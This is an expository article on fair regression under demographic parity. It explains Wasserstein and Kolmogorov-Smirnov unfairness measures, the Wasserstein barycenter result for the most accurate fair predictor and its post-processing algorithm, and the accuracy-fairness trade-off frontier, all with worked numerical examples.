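# Wasserstein fair regression and its accuracy-fairness trade-off compared with in-processing and post-processing methods

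## What is fair regression, and how is unfairness measured?

Fair regression is machine learning that predicts a number about a person, such as a salary, a grade or the risk of defaulting on a loan, while limiting how far the predictions differ between groups. Most research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with classification, where the output is a yes or a no. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, argued that this misses much of what happens in practice. People who lend, hire or admit students usually work from scores and make the final decision themselves, and they often resist tools that return only a yes or a no, because such tools limit their autonomy. The developer may not know what cut-off the lender will apply to the scores, so a useful guarantee has to cover their whole range.

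### Regression and the group label

Each person in the data has features X (such as a CV or credit history), an outcome Y, and a sensitive attribute S, which is a group label such as sex or race. Predictions should not depend on S, in a sense still to be defined. Squared loss is the square of the prediction error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The prediction that minimizes expected squared loss is the regression function f\*(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s], the average outcome among people with the same features and group label.

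Suppose two applicants look identical on paper, and one goes on to earn 8 and the other 12. Predicting 10 for both costs 4 on average. Predicting 13 costs (25 + 1)/2 = 13, which is the same 4 plus 3², the squared distance from the best prediction. This split holds for any predictor g:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f\*)²] + E[(g − f\*)²]

The noise term, E[(Y − f\*)²], does not depend on g. The remaining term, E[(g − f\*)²], is the excess risk R of g, the accuracy lost by using g instead of f\*. The most accurate fair predictor is therefore the fair g closest to f\*, which Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) looked for in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. In their example, Y is the current market salary, so f\* reproduces any discrimination in the market.

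Deleting S from the data does not fix this, because other features often carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such features redundant encodings. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan) gives the example of US zip codes, which often correlate strongly with race because of past segregation. A fairness requirement must therefore apply to the predictions themselves.

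### Demographic parity and its weaker relatives

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence, is the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(g(X, S) ≤ t | S = s) = P(g(X, S) ≤ t | S = s′) for every value t and every pair of groups s, s′

In words: wherever someone puts the cut-off, the same share of each group falls below it.

Suppose a model gives three people in group A the scores 10, 20 and 30, and three people in group B the scores 14, 30 and 46. With a threshold of 15, two people in each group pass, so an auditor who checked only that threshold would find nothing wrong. With a threshold of 25, one person in A passes and two in B. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) pointed out that when a classifier turns a score into a decision, parity at one threshold need not hold at another. They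 called parity at all thresholds "strong demographic parity", and fair regression uses this definition.

Equal averages are also too weak a criterion. Group A averages 20 and group B averages 30, so subtracting 10 from every score in B makes the averages equal. The scores in B become 4, 20 and 36, but a prize for scores above 35 would still go only to B, and so would a penalty for scores below 5. *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2025) therefore separates expectation-based criteria, which compare averages, from distribution-based ones. For a continuous outcome, *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) distinguishes "strong" from "weak" demographic fairness, where strong implies weak but not the reverse. The weak forms are still used because averages are easier to interpret, and easier to build into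 training, than whole distributions.

Other criteria concern a model's errors rather than its predictions. Accuracy parity requires the average error to be the same in each group. The bounded group loss of Agarwal and colleagues requires each group's average error to stay below a set limit. A model can meet either condition and still predict much higher salaries for men than for women if the data contain that gap.

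### Why parity is disputed

The main objection to demographic parity is that groups may really differ in the outcome. Hardt and colleagues point out that if the true outcome Y is correlated with the group label, parity forbids even a perfect predictor, one that always returns Y. It seems odd to call this predictor discriminatory when its predictions simply match what happens. They add that parity does not ensure fair treatment, because a firm could pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still satisfy parity, as long as it picked the same percentage of each group. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires predictions to be independent of the group only among people with the same true outcome, so a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

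The usual defence of parity is that the recorded outcome may itself be biased. Foulds and Pan point to labels that come from prejudiced annotators, and to grades that reflect poverty and racism as well as ability. They also distinguish predicting an outcome from allocating a good. A lender may predict repayment perfectly and still have reasons of equity to lend on other terms. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) examine the rule that parity is right if and only if group differences in the features come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors. They give two counterexamples and conclude that whether parity is right does not depend only on whether those differences are just.

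Law has been another reason. US hiring guidelines from 1978 contain the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule tests for approximate parity at one threshold. In the example above, the model passes at a cut-off of 15 and fails at 25. Hertweck and colleagues cite evidence that vendors of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a hard constraint. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind decades-old federal guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring was under White House review in October 2026. That description fits the 1978 guidelines, so the rule may lose its standing.

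Fair regression starts after someone has chosen parity as the goal. Its mathematics can be used to work out how much accuracy is lost by imposing parity, but not whether parity is the right goal.

### Distances from parity

Exact parity is rare in practice and often reduces accuracy too much, so researchers need to measure how far a model falls short of it. The relevant measures use the quantile function Q(u), which gives the prediction at rank u within a group, from the lowest prediction (u near 0) to the highest (u = 1). For group A, Q is 10 over the lowest third of ranks, 20 over the middle third and 30 over the highest third.

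The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at least cost. In general, computing it means searching over all ways of pairing the values of one group with those of the other. For single numbers the search is unnecessary, because pairing equal ranks is always optimal. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, use this standard result to write the distance of order p as

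W_p = ( ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|^p du )^(1/p), with u running from 0 to 1

W1 is the average gap at equal ranks, W2 the root-mean-square gap, and W∞ the largest gap. In the example:

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Highest | 30 | 46 | 16 |

So W1 = (4 + 10 + 16)/3 = 10, W2 = √((16 + 100 + 256)/3) = √124 ≈ 11.1, and W∞ = 16. If we instead pair the two people who both score 30, the person who scores 20 must be paired with the one who scores 46, and the distances become 4, 26 and 0. Their average is still 10, but the root-mean-square rises to about 15.2 because squaring the distances gives long moves more weight.

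The three Wasserstein distances differ here because the gap widens toward the top. When the gap is constant, they are equal. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2018) gives the standard case, in which two normal distributions with the same spread, one shifted by μ, are |μ| apart for every order p.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is based on shares of people rather than gaps between scores. It is the largest difference between two groups in the share of people predicted below the same cut-off. For a cut-off between 10 and 14, a third of group A falls below it and nobody in group B does. Between 14 and 20, the shares are equal. Between 20 and 30, they are two thirds of A and one third of B, and between 30 and 46, all of A and two thirds of B. The largest difference is a third, so KS = 1/3.

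W1 and KS both measure differences in pass rates between groups. KS is the difference at the threshold where it is largest. Jiang and colleagues proved that, for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the difference averaged over all thresholds. If the scores in the example lie on a scale from 0 to 100, the pass rates differ by a third over 4 + 10 + 16 = 30 points of the scale and are equal over the other 70, so the average difference is 10 percentage points, or 0.1. Dividing the scores by 100 reduces W1 from 10 to 0.1, which matches this average.

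Now multiply every prediction by ten, so that A has 100, 200 and 300 and B has 140, 300 and 460.

| Distance | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 | 100 |
| W2 | 11.1 | 111.4 |
| W∞ | 16 | 160 |
| KS | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When every prediction is multiplied by ten, the Wasserstein distances grow tenfold and KS does not change. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, criticize KS for this, because stretching all predictions also stretches the disparities between groups, and a measure of unfairness should reflect that. Their own measure U, a weighted sum of squared W2 distances from the groups to a common middle distribution, grows a hundredfold. This is a good argument if the prediction is a sum of money that someone will pay. It is weaker if the scores are only compared with a cut-off that moves with the scale,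 since the same people pass as before. Switching from dollars to cents also multiplies W2 by 100, though it affects nobody, so a reported W2 of 0.1 means little without the units of the outcome.

All four distances are zero exactly when parity holds. Otherwise they can disagree badly. If everyone in A gets 50 and everyone in B gets 50.1, KS is 1, its maximum, while every Wasserstein distance is 0.1. If two groups of a thousand people have identical predictions except that the top-ranked person in B gets a million more, KS is at most 0.001, W1 is 1,000 and W∞ is a million. Chzhen and Schreuder proved a link in one direction. If the predictions have a bounded density, meaning they do not bunch too tightly around any value, a small U guarantees a small KS. But the bound on KS depends on the fourth root of U, so with the density bound held fixed, U must shrink by a factor of 10,000 to make the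 KS bound ten times tighter. A method tuned on one distance may therefore look mediocre on another, and some published rankings could depend on which distance was used.

Papers also use the same name for different definitions. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population rather than with the other group, which halves the KS figure in the example to 1/6.

Two groups with identical underlying distributions will almost always show some distance in a finite sample. To account for this, del Barrio and colleagues derived confidence intervals for the Wasserstein distance and a test of whether it is below a user-set tolerance. Li and colleagues also test for fairness with a Wasserstein distance, but they apply it to the data instead of the predictions, measuring the least distance the data would have to move for the model to meet a criterion such as equal averages.

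### Where a method intervenes

Researchers sort fairness methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training itself, for example by adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss. Post-processing adjusts the predictions of a base model, which is trained without a fairness constraint and left unchanged.

Wasserstein is a distance, and fairness methods use it before, during and after training. Wang and colleagues cite a pre-processing method that moves the groups' data toward a common distribution. Jiang and colleagues add a W1 penalty to the training of logistic regression and, in the same paper, offer a post-processing method based on the same distance. The best-known Wasserstein method for regression, by Chzhen and colleagues, is also post-processing. Comparing Wasserstein methods with post-processing methods therefore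 means comparing two overlapping sets. It is more sensible to compare using the distance during training with using it afterwards, or to compare it with KS or another measure at the same stage.

Methods also differ in whether they can use the group label when they predict. A group-aware predictor, g(x, s), can use it, while a group-blind predictor, g(x), cannot, though its developer can still use the labels during training. The difference matters a good deal for corrections based on rank. In the example, a score of 30 is the top of group A and the middle of group B. A group-aware correction can give two people with that score, one from each group, different new scores, whereas a group-blind correction that starts from the score alone must give both the same one. Chzhen and colleagues assume that the label is available at prediction, while Jiang and colleagues include a variant of their penalty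 that does not need it.

### The frontier

Predicting the same number for everyone achieves parity, but it is harder to achieve parity while keeping predictions accurate. The standard tool for comparing predictors on two goals is Pareto dominance. In the definition Chzhen and Schreuder use, one predictor dominates another if it is at least as good on both excess risk and unfairness and strictly better on one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of predictors that no other predictor dominates. On the frontier, neither accuracy nor fairness can improve without a loss in the other.

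Suppose the six scores in the example are the regression function's values. Leaving them unchanged gives zero excess risk and a W2 of 11.1. Predicting 25 for everyone reduces W2 to zero but raises the excess risk to about 144. Giving each person in B the score of the equally ranked person in A also reduces W2 to zero, with an excess risk of 372/6 = 62, so it dominates the constant prediction. It does not dominate the original scores, which are less fair but more accurate. It is also not on the frontier, because the most accurate rule with exact parity moves both groups to their Wasserstein barycenter, a distribution between the two.

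A frontier depends on the measure of unfairness and the set of allowed predictors. Replacing W2 with KS may change which predictors are undominated. Forbidding use of the group label can only worsen the frontier or leave it unchanged, because every group-blind predictor is also a group-aware predictor that ignores the label. If one method has lower error and another has lower unfairness, neither dominates, and a proper comparison has to vary how strongly each method enforces fairness and compare the resulting curves.

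## What is the most accurate prediction under exact demographic parity?

The frontier runs from the regression function to the most accurate predictor with exact parity. In 2020, two teams independently derived this predictor under squared loss: Chzhen and colleagues, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*. It ranks people within their own group by the regression function, then assigns everyone at a given rank the average of the groups' values at that rank, weighting each group by its share of the population.

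### The theorem

Write ν_s for the distribution of f\* within group s, and p_s for that group's share of the population. The theorem is

min E[(g − f\*)²] over all g with exact parity = min Σ p_s W2²(ν_s, ν) over all distributions ν

The left side is the smallest excess risk of any fair predictor. The right side is U(f\*), the unfairness of the regression function. So under this measure, the unfairness of f\* equals the accuracy we must give up to remove it. The ν that attains the minimum is the groups' barycenter, which is also the distribution of the best fair predictions.

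For an individual, the formula is

g\*(x, s) = Σ p_s′ Q_s′(u), summed over all groups s′, with u = F_s(f\*(x, s))

Here F_s(t) is the share of group s whose value of f\* is at most t, so u is the person's rank within their own group. Q_s′(u) is the value of f\* at the same rank in group s′.

In the running example, with two groups of equal size, the formula gives:

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B | Fair value | Change for A | Change for B |
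|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10 | 14 | 12 | +2 | −2 |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 25 | +5 | −5 |
| Highest | 30 | 46 | 38 | +8 | −8 |

The excess risk is (4 + 25 + 64)/3 = 31. The squared W2 distance between the groups was 124, so the cost is exactly a quarter of it. The quarter comes from the group sizes. At every rank, people in A move by p_B times the gap and people in B by p_A times the gap, so the cost for two groups is

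p_A p_B² W2² + p_B p_A² W2² = p_A p_B W2²

This product is largest, at 1/4, when the groups are equal in size. If A were a tenth of the population, removing the same gap would increase the error by 0.09 × 124 ≈ 11.

The formula also gives the increase in mean squared error for any other way of reaching parity that keeps people's rank within their group. Moving everyone to a common distribution ν raises the error by 31 plus the squared W2 distance from ν to the barycenter. Giving group B the scores of group A raises it by 31 + 31 = 62, and predicting 25 for everyone raises it by 31 + 113 = 144. Both totals match the earlier direct calculations.

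Suppose f\* is normally distributed in two groups of equal size, with mean 40 and standard deviation 6 in group A, and mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group B. The barycenter is then normal with mean 45 and standard deviation 8, and mean squared error increases by (10² + 4²)/4 = 29. Of this increase, 25 comes from closing the gap between the averages and 4 from matching the spreads. Someone in A with a value of 46 and someone in B with a value of 60 are both one standard deviation above their group's average, so both get a prediction of 53.

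### Why no fair predictor does better

Any predictor g with exact parity has the same distribution of predictions, ν, in every group. Within group A, replacing each person's value of f\* with g's prediction moves the distribution ν_A onto ν. The mean squared change is at least W2²(ν_A, ν), which is defined as the smallest mean squared change that any way of moving ν_A onto ν can achieve. The same holds in every other group, so the excess risk of g is at least the weighted sum of these squared distances. That sum is smallest when ν is the barycenter, where it equals U(f\*), so no fair predictor can have an excess risk below U(f\*).

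To show that some predictor reaches this bound, we need to find how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total squared change. Take two people with values a < b and two new values c < d. Giving d to the lower person and c to the higher one makes the total squared change 2(b − a)(d − c) larger than keeping them in order. Swapping the new values of any out-of-order pair therefore reduces the total, so matching equal ranks minimizes it. A predictor that gives each person the value in ν at their rank within their group achieves this minimum. It also satisfies demographic parity, because ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so applying one function to everyone's rank produces the same distribution in every group.

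The last step is to choose ν. At each rank u, the common value q that minimizes Σ p_s (Q_s(u) − q)² is the average of the Q_s(u), weighted by p_s. This average never decreases as u rises, so it is a valid quantile function and defines the optimal ν, which completes the proof.

Le Gouic and colleagues proved the result for parity and for any other fairness requirement that concerns only the groups' prediction distributions, such as a cap on how much average predictions may vary between groups. Under each requirement, the smallest excess risk equals the smallest weighted squared W2 distance from the groups' current distributions to a permitted set of distributions.

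### What the theorem assumes

Both the split of the error into noise and excess risk and the averaging at each rank depend on squared loss. Other losses need a different average, described at the end of this section.

Ties are a bigger problem, because the theorem assumes that no positive fraction of a group shares a single value of f\*. The six scores in the running example break this assumption, and the formula works there only because the thirds of A line up with the thirds of B. Suppose instead that everyone in A has the value 20, while half of B has 10 and half has 40. The barycenter for equal groups puts half of the people at 15 and half at 30, and reaching it requires splitting group A by lot. Le Gouic and colleagues give a randomized version of the formula for such cases. A rule that uses only the score and may not randomize has to give everyone in A the same number, and parity then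 requires that number for everyone in B. The best such constant has an excess risk of about 119, compared with 62.5 for the lottery. In some uses, though, a lottery between people with the same expected outcome would plainly be unacceptable.

The formula also requires each person's group label at prediction time, because it changes a score of 30 to 38 in group A and to 25 in group B.

The minimum is taken over all functions of the features and the label. A smaller family, such as models with few parameters, may not contain the best adjustment, as Wang and colleagues point out. However, *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) shows that when the model is linear and the features are normally distributed, the best fair predictor is also linear within each group, with its slopes rescaled and its intercept shifted.

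### The algorithm

In practice nobody knows f\*, the groups' distributions or their exact shares, so Chzhen and colleagues replace each with an estimate.

1. Fit a base model on data that include outcomes. Any regression method will do.
2. Take a further sample of people from each group. Their features and group labels are necessary but their outcomes are not, which is the sense in which these data are "unlabeled". Split each group's sample into two halves.
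3. Compute the base model's prediction for all of these people and add jitter, a tiny random number drawn evenly from −σ to σ. The authors suggest a σ of about 0.00001.
4. Sort the predictions in each half. In each group, one sorted list will serve for finding ranks and the other for looking up values.
5. For a new person, compute the base prediction, add jitter, and find its position in the rank list of the person's own group.
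6. Go to the same relative position in every group's value list, and average the values found there, weighting each group by its estimated share.

Suppose A has 50 people in each list, B has 200, and A makes up a fifth of the population. A new applicant from A is 40th in A's rank list. The algorithm looks up the 40th of A's 50 values and the 160th of B's 200. If these are 52 and 60, the fair prediction is 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 60 = 58.4. The algorithm sorts the lists only once. Each prediction then needs one search in a sorted list, which takes about twenty comparisons even for a million people.

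This is post-processing, so a firm could apply steps 2 to 6 to a model it bought and cannot inspect. Both teams describe their methods this way.

The jitter can matter to people because some models, such as decision trees, give many people the same prediction. If 30% of a group share one base prediction, jitter of any size automatically carries out the lottery described above. It scatters these people at random over 30% of the group's ranks, and their final predictions can then differ a good deal.

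Le Gouic and colleagues propose a similar plug-in procedure. It corrects predictions for a fixed batch of people whose features are already known, and it randomizes where the groups' samples cannot be matched one to one. They prove that the distribution of its predictions converges to the barycenter as the amount of data grows, but they do not prove how fast.

### How fair and how accurate is the estimate?

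Chzhen and colleagues proved two fairness bounds that hold for any base model and any data distribution. Both are stated in KS distance and depend on N, the number of unlabeled people in the smaller of the two groups compared.

One bound applies to the KS distance after averaging over all the samples the developer might have drawn. This distance is at most 2/(N + 2), or about 0.002 for N = 1,000, and is exactly zero if the two groups' samples have the same size. The distance for a single sample can be larger, because one sample may favour group A and another group B, and the two errors cancel in the average.

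A developer who has drawn one sample and deployed one model will care more about the other bound, which limits the expected KS distance of the fitted predictor to at most 6/√(N + 1). With N = 1,000 people in the smaller group, the bound is 0.19, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 14,400 people. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual distance is often much smaller. In the benchmarks published with the method, it had the lowest KS distance of the methods compared, but usually not the lowest error.

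Neither bound requires the base model to be accurate. If the model is very inaccurate, the corrected predictions are useless but still fair, because the correction uses only ranks, and ranks are evenly spread regardless of the model's accuracy.

Accuracy needs stronger assumptions. The base model must approach f\* at a known rate as its training data grow, and the density of f\* within each group must stay between two positive limits. Given these, the expected absolute difference between the estimate and the ideal fair predictor g\* is at most a constant times the largest of three terms:

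- the error of the base model as an estimate of f\*;
- the average of 1/√N_s over the groups, which is the price of not knowing the groups' distributions;
- √(K/N), for K groups and N observed group labels, which is the price of not knowing the groups' shares.

Unlabeled data are often easy to obtain, and with enough of them the base model's error dominates, so the corrected model approaches g\* at the same rate as the base model approaches f\*. The lower limit on the density is a strong assumption because it excludes normal distributions, whose density falls toward zero in the tails. Chzhen and colleagues believe that a weaker condition would suffice, and their experiments went well without the lower limit, but they regard the upper limit as essential.

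The theorem is about correcting f\*, but the algorithm corrects an estimate of f\*, so it finds approximately the fair predictor nearest to the base model. If the base model is systematically wrong, this may not be the fair predictor nearest to f\*. Methods that address fairness during training could therefore, in principle, be more accurate.

### What the correction does to people

If one person's value of f\* is at least as high as that of another person in the same group, their fair prediction is also at least as high, because both steps of the formula, from value to rank and from rank to new value, preserve order. For example, a firm that corrects its salary predictions for sex will keep the same ranking among women and among men.

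The order does change between groups. The top person in A and the middle person in B both started at 30 and ended 13 points apart. Chzhen and colleagues defend this on the principle that two candidates with the same market-salary rank in their own groups should receive the same salary. The principle is attractive if the market underpays one group across the board, since rank is then a better measure of a person's merit than the market price. It is much less attractive if the groups differ in what they can do, because equal ranks then don't mean equal merit.

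Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) warn in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* that keeping the order within groups can reproduce biases inside a group. If a model underrates older women, a correction for sex alone leaves them at the bottom of the women's ranking. They propose letting experts choose the shape of the common distribution, for example a normal curve for university grades. They bound the resulting excess risk by twice the sum of the barycenter's excess risk and the squared W2 distance from the chosen distribution to the barycenter. When predictions are single numbers, the factor of two is unnecessary because the two terms simply add up, as in the example above. But changing the common shape does not reorder anyone within a group, so it can narrow such a gap without closing it.

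The overall mean stays the same. In the running example, it is 25 before and after. Hu and colleagues note that a company that corrects its salaries this way spends as much as before. This is consistent with a calculation by Chzhen and colleagues, in which paying the fair salary to one person from each group at the same rank costs extra whenever the larger group earns more, because such a pair does not reflect the group sizes. Suppose A is 20% of the population and B is 80%, and the middle person earns 20 in A and 30 in B. Their fair salary is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 28, so the pair costs 56 instead of 50. But there are four people in B for each one in A, so the person in A gains 8, the four in B lose 2 each, and the total does not change.

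### Who moves most

In that example the minority moved four times as far as the majority. This follows from weighting the groups by population share, which minimizes the total error, and it is not the only possible choice. Chzhen and Schreuder compare it with equal weights and with inverse weights, which are proportional to one over the group's share. Applied to the running example, with A at 20% of the population, the three choices give:

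| Weights on A and B | Fair values | Average change for A | Average change for B | Overall mean (28 before) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 0.2, 0.8 | 13.2, 28, 42.8 | +8 | −2 | 28 | 19.8 |
| Equal: 0.5, 0.5 | 12, 25, 38 | +5 | −5 | 25 | 31 |
| Inverse: 0.8, 0.2 | 10.8, 22, 33.2 | +2 | −8 | 22 | 64.5 |

All three satisfy parity exactly. Proportional weights raise the minority's predictions to roughly where the majority's were, and inverse weights lower the majority's predictions to the minority's level. Chzhen and Schreuder saw the same pattern when they corrected a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, on data about crime in US communities. They leave the choice of weights to the practitioner and experts in the application.

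If the predictions in the table are salaries, equal weights cut the wage bill by more than a tenth and inverse weights cut it by more than a fifth. Chzhen and Schreuder write that equal weights leave the salary budget unchanged, but equal weights preserve the unweighted average of the two groups' averages, which matches the wage bill only when the groups are the same size. If a high prediction is bad for the person, as with a risk score, raising the minority's predictions to the majority's level does not help the minority.

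Proportional weights also spread the loss of accuracy unevenly. In the same example, the excess risk is 0.8² × 124 ≈ 79 within group A and 0.2² × 124 ≈ 5 within group B, so the minority's predictions lose sixteen times as much accuracy as the majority's. With two groups, equal weights remove this imbalance, since every prediction then moves half the gap and both groups have an excess risk of 31. However, the overall excess risk rises from 19.8 to 31, and most of it falls on the majority. With three or more groups, equal weights do not generally equalize the errors, because some groups may lie farther from the barycenter than others.

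In their note on a prediction that complies with parity, Chzhen and Schreuder extended this idea to predictors that may not use the group label. They divide people by whether their features are more common in group 1, more common in group 2, or equally common in both, and leave the prediction unchanged in the last case. In the other two cases, they compute a kind of rank, based on how far one group outnumbers the other among people with such features, and predict the equally weighted average of the two cases' values at that rank. The resulting predictor satisfies parity and gives both groups the same excess risk.

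They then argue against using this rule, because it in effect treats people as members of whichever group they resemble. Someone from the disadvantaged group whose features are typical of the other group gets the other group's correction, and so may end up worse off than with no correction. They conclude that it is better to let the predictor use the group label. They leave open whether some other group-blind rule could satisfy parity with a smaller error.

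### Other losses

Squared loss works well for predicting an average, but less well when a few extreme outcomes distort the data or when predicting too low does more harm than predicting too high. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to a wide class of losses. It starts from the fact that any function of a person's rank within their group automatically satisfies parity. Finding the best fair predictor therefore means finding the best increasing function of rank, with no separate fairness constraint.

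When the outcome depends on the features and the group only through one number, f\*(x, s), the expected loss from predicting q can be written as C(z, q), where z is the value of that number. Matching equal ranks is still optimal if f\* has no ties and ∂²C/∂z∂q is negative. A negative derivative means that raising a prediction helps more, or hurts less, the higher the person's value of f\*. Under these conditions, the best common value at rank u is the q that minimizes Σ p_s C(Q_s(u), q). Squared loss meets the derivative condition because its derivative is −2.

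So people keep their ranks, and the loss decides only how to combine the groups' values at each rank:

| Loss | Fair value at each rank |
|---|---|
| Squared loss | Weighted average of the groups' values |
| Cross-entropy, for predicting a probability | Weighted average of the groups' probabilities |
| Poisson loss, for predicting a count | Weighted average of the groups' expected counts |
| Absolute error | Median of the pooled outcomes of people at that rank |

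Absolute error behaves differently from the rest because its best prediction at each rank is the median of the pooled outcomes, which depends on how widely outcomes vary around f\*. In the middle-rank example, the values are 20 in A and 30 in B, and A is 20% of the population. If outcomes hardly vary around f\*, four fifths of the pooled outcomes lie close to 30, so the median is also close to 30 and nearly all of the adjustment falls on the minority. If outcomes vary widely in a symmetric bell shape, the median moves toward the weighted average of 28. The median usually has no closed formula.

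Chzhen and Schreuder had earlier extended the theorem differently, by measuring the distance between g and f\* with powers other than two. With the first power, the fair value at each rank is a weighted median of the groups' values. For two groups of unequal size, this is always the larger group's value, so the larger group's predictions do not change. The fair predictions still preserve the order within groups, but no longer preserve the overall mean. Chzhen and Schreuder minimize the distance to the best unconstrained prediction, whereas Feng and colleagues minimize the loss on actual outcomes. The two goals are equivalent under squared loss but not under absolute error.

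To estimate the fair predictor, Feng and colleagues fit a separate model for each group and convert its predictions to ranks. They then pool the groups and fit the increasing function from rank to outcome that has the smallest loss. Unlike the algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues, this second step needs outcomes, but it doesn't need a formula for C. It also fits one curve for all groups, which helps when some groups are small. The convergence rate depends on how smooth the true curve is. With two bounded derivatives, the error shrinks no faster than about n^−0.36 under their bound, compared with n^−0.5 for a simple average.

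They tested the method on data from 1,994 US communities, predicting quantiles of the violent crime rate with race, in four categories, as the sensitive attribute. They used pinball loss, which for the 75% quantile penalizes underprediction three times as heavily as overprediction. Across 100 random splits of the data, their method had a lower loss than a 2022 method by Liu and colleagues that looks for the fair function closest to an unconstrained quantile estimate, and it kept the KS distance low. They also predicted how many daily activities 12,766 participants in a US health survey needed help with, using Poisson loss and marital status as the sensitive attribute. They compared the method only with ordinary Poisson regression in that test, so it shows that the correction works but not whether it beats other fair methods.

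The assumption that one number determines the whole distribution of outcomes is restrictive. It fails, for example, if two people have the same expected salary but one person's salary is much more uncertain. Feng and colleagues list this case as an open problem. Under squared loss this failure does no harm because, as Wang and colleagues note, only the average outcome matters.

Other work keeps squared loss but changes the fairness requirement. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires parity in only part of the distribution and again arrives at a barycenter problem, but over a restricted set of distributions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) builds on the equality between risk and unfairness to address causal fairness criteria.

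## How much accuracy does each degree of fairness cost?

Chzhen and Schreuder derived the frontier that runs from exact parity to the regression function f\*. They fix a relaxation level α between 0 and 1 and look for the predictor g with the smallest excess risk among those whose unfairness is at most α times that of the regression function, so that U(g) ≤ α U(f\*). Setting α = 0 requires exact parity, and setting α = 1 requires no reduction in unfairness.

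### The best partly fair predictor

The solution is a weighted average of the two ends:

g_α(x, s) = √α f\*(x, s) + (1 − √α) g\*(x, s)

Here g\* is the exactly fair predictor, which gives the same value to people at the same rank in their own groups. If α = 1/4, then √α is one half, and everyone gets the midpoint between their original prediction and their fair one. In the running example, the fair prediction for the top person in each group is 38, so the top person in group A goes from 30 to 34 and the top person in group B goes from 46 to 42. The gap at that rank falls from 16 to 8.

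The square root comes from the definition of U, which adds up squared distances. Shrinking every gap by a factor of √α shrinks U by a factor of α. Everyone also moves a share 1 − √α of the way to exact parity, and the full move has an excess risk of U(f\*). So

R(g_α) = (1 − √α)² U(f\*) and U(g_α) = α U(f\*)

Taking square roots and adding the two eliminates α:

√R + √U = √U(f\*)

In the running example, the right side is √31 ≈ 5.57. Lost accuracy and remaining unfairness add up to this total at every point on the frontier.

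The predictors at both ends of the frontier preserve the order of people within each group and, with population weights, the overall mean, so any weighted average of the two does as well. A firm that stores both predictions for each person can move along the frontier by changing the weights, without retraining. It needs to estimate only one number, U(f\*), to draw the whole curve. In theory, training with a penalty on U traces the same curve.

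### Why no predictor lies below the curve

In the proof, the distance between two predictors is their root-mean-square difference. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two predictors is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

Take any predictor g. Its distance from f\* is √R(g), by the definition of excess risk. Its distance from the nearest exactly fair predictor is √U(g), because the barycenter theorem works from any starting predictor and not only from f\*. A route from f\* to g, and then on to the fair predictor nearest to g, therefore has length √R(g) + √U(g). The route ends at an exactly fair predictor, and no such predictor is closer to f\* than √U(f\*). Hence

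√R(g) + √U(g) ≥ √U(f\*)

If g keeps at most a share α of the unfairness of f\*, then √U(g) is at most √α √U(f\*), so √R(g) is at least (1 − √α) √U(f\*).

The predictor g_α reaches this bound because it lies on the straight line from f\* to g\*, a fraction 1 − √α of the way along. Its unfairness is at most α U(f\*), since g\* is fair and its squared distance from g_α is exactly α U(f\*). Its unfairness can't be smaller, because its distance from f\* plus the square root of its unfairness would then be less than √U(f\*), which the bound rules out. If g gives many people the same prediction, the nearest fair predictor may have to be randomized, but the bound on the distance from f\* also covers randomized predictors.

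Chzhen and Schreuder state the result more generally. They show that, for any set of points in a space with distances and barycenters, the way to bring the points closer to their barycenter with the least movement is to move each one the same fraction of the way along its shortest path there. The argument isn't specific to predictions, so the same formula reappears under a causal definition of fairness at the end of this section.

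### Two prices for halving unfairness

The literature puts the accuracy loss from halving unfairness at about 8.6% or 25% of the loss from exact parity, depending on whether unfairness is measured by U or by W2 distance. Chzhen and Schreuder give the lower figure, which is for halving U: (1 − √0.5)² ≈ 0.086. The higher figure is for halving the W2 distance between two groups. Because U is proportional to the square of W2, this reduces U to a quarter of its original value (α = 1/4), and the relative loss is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

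| Share of U kept (α) | Share of W2 kept (√α) | Share of the full price paid | Excess risk in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 8.6% | 2.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 7.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 47% | 14.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 81% | 25.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31 |

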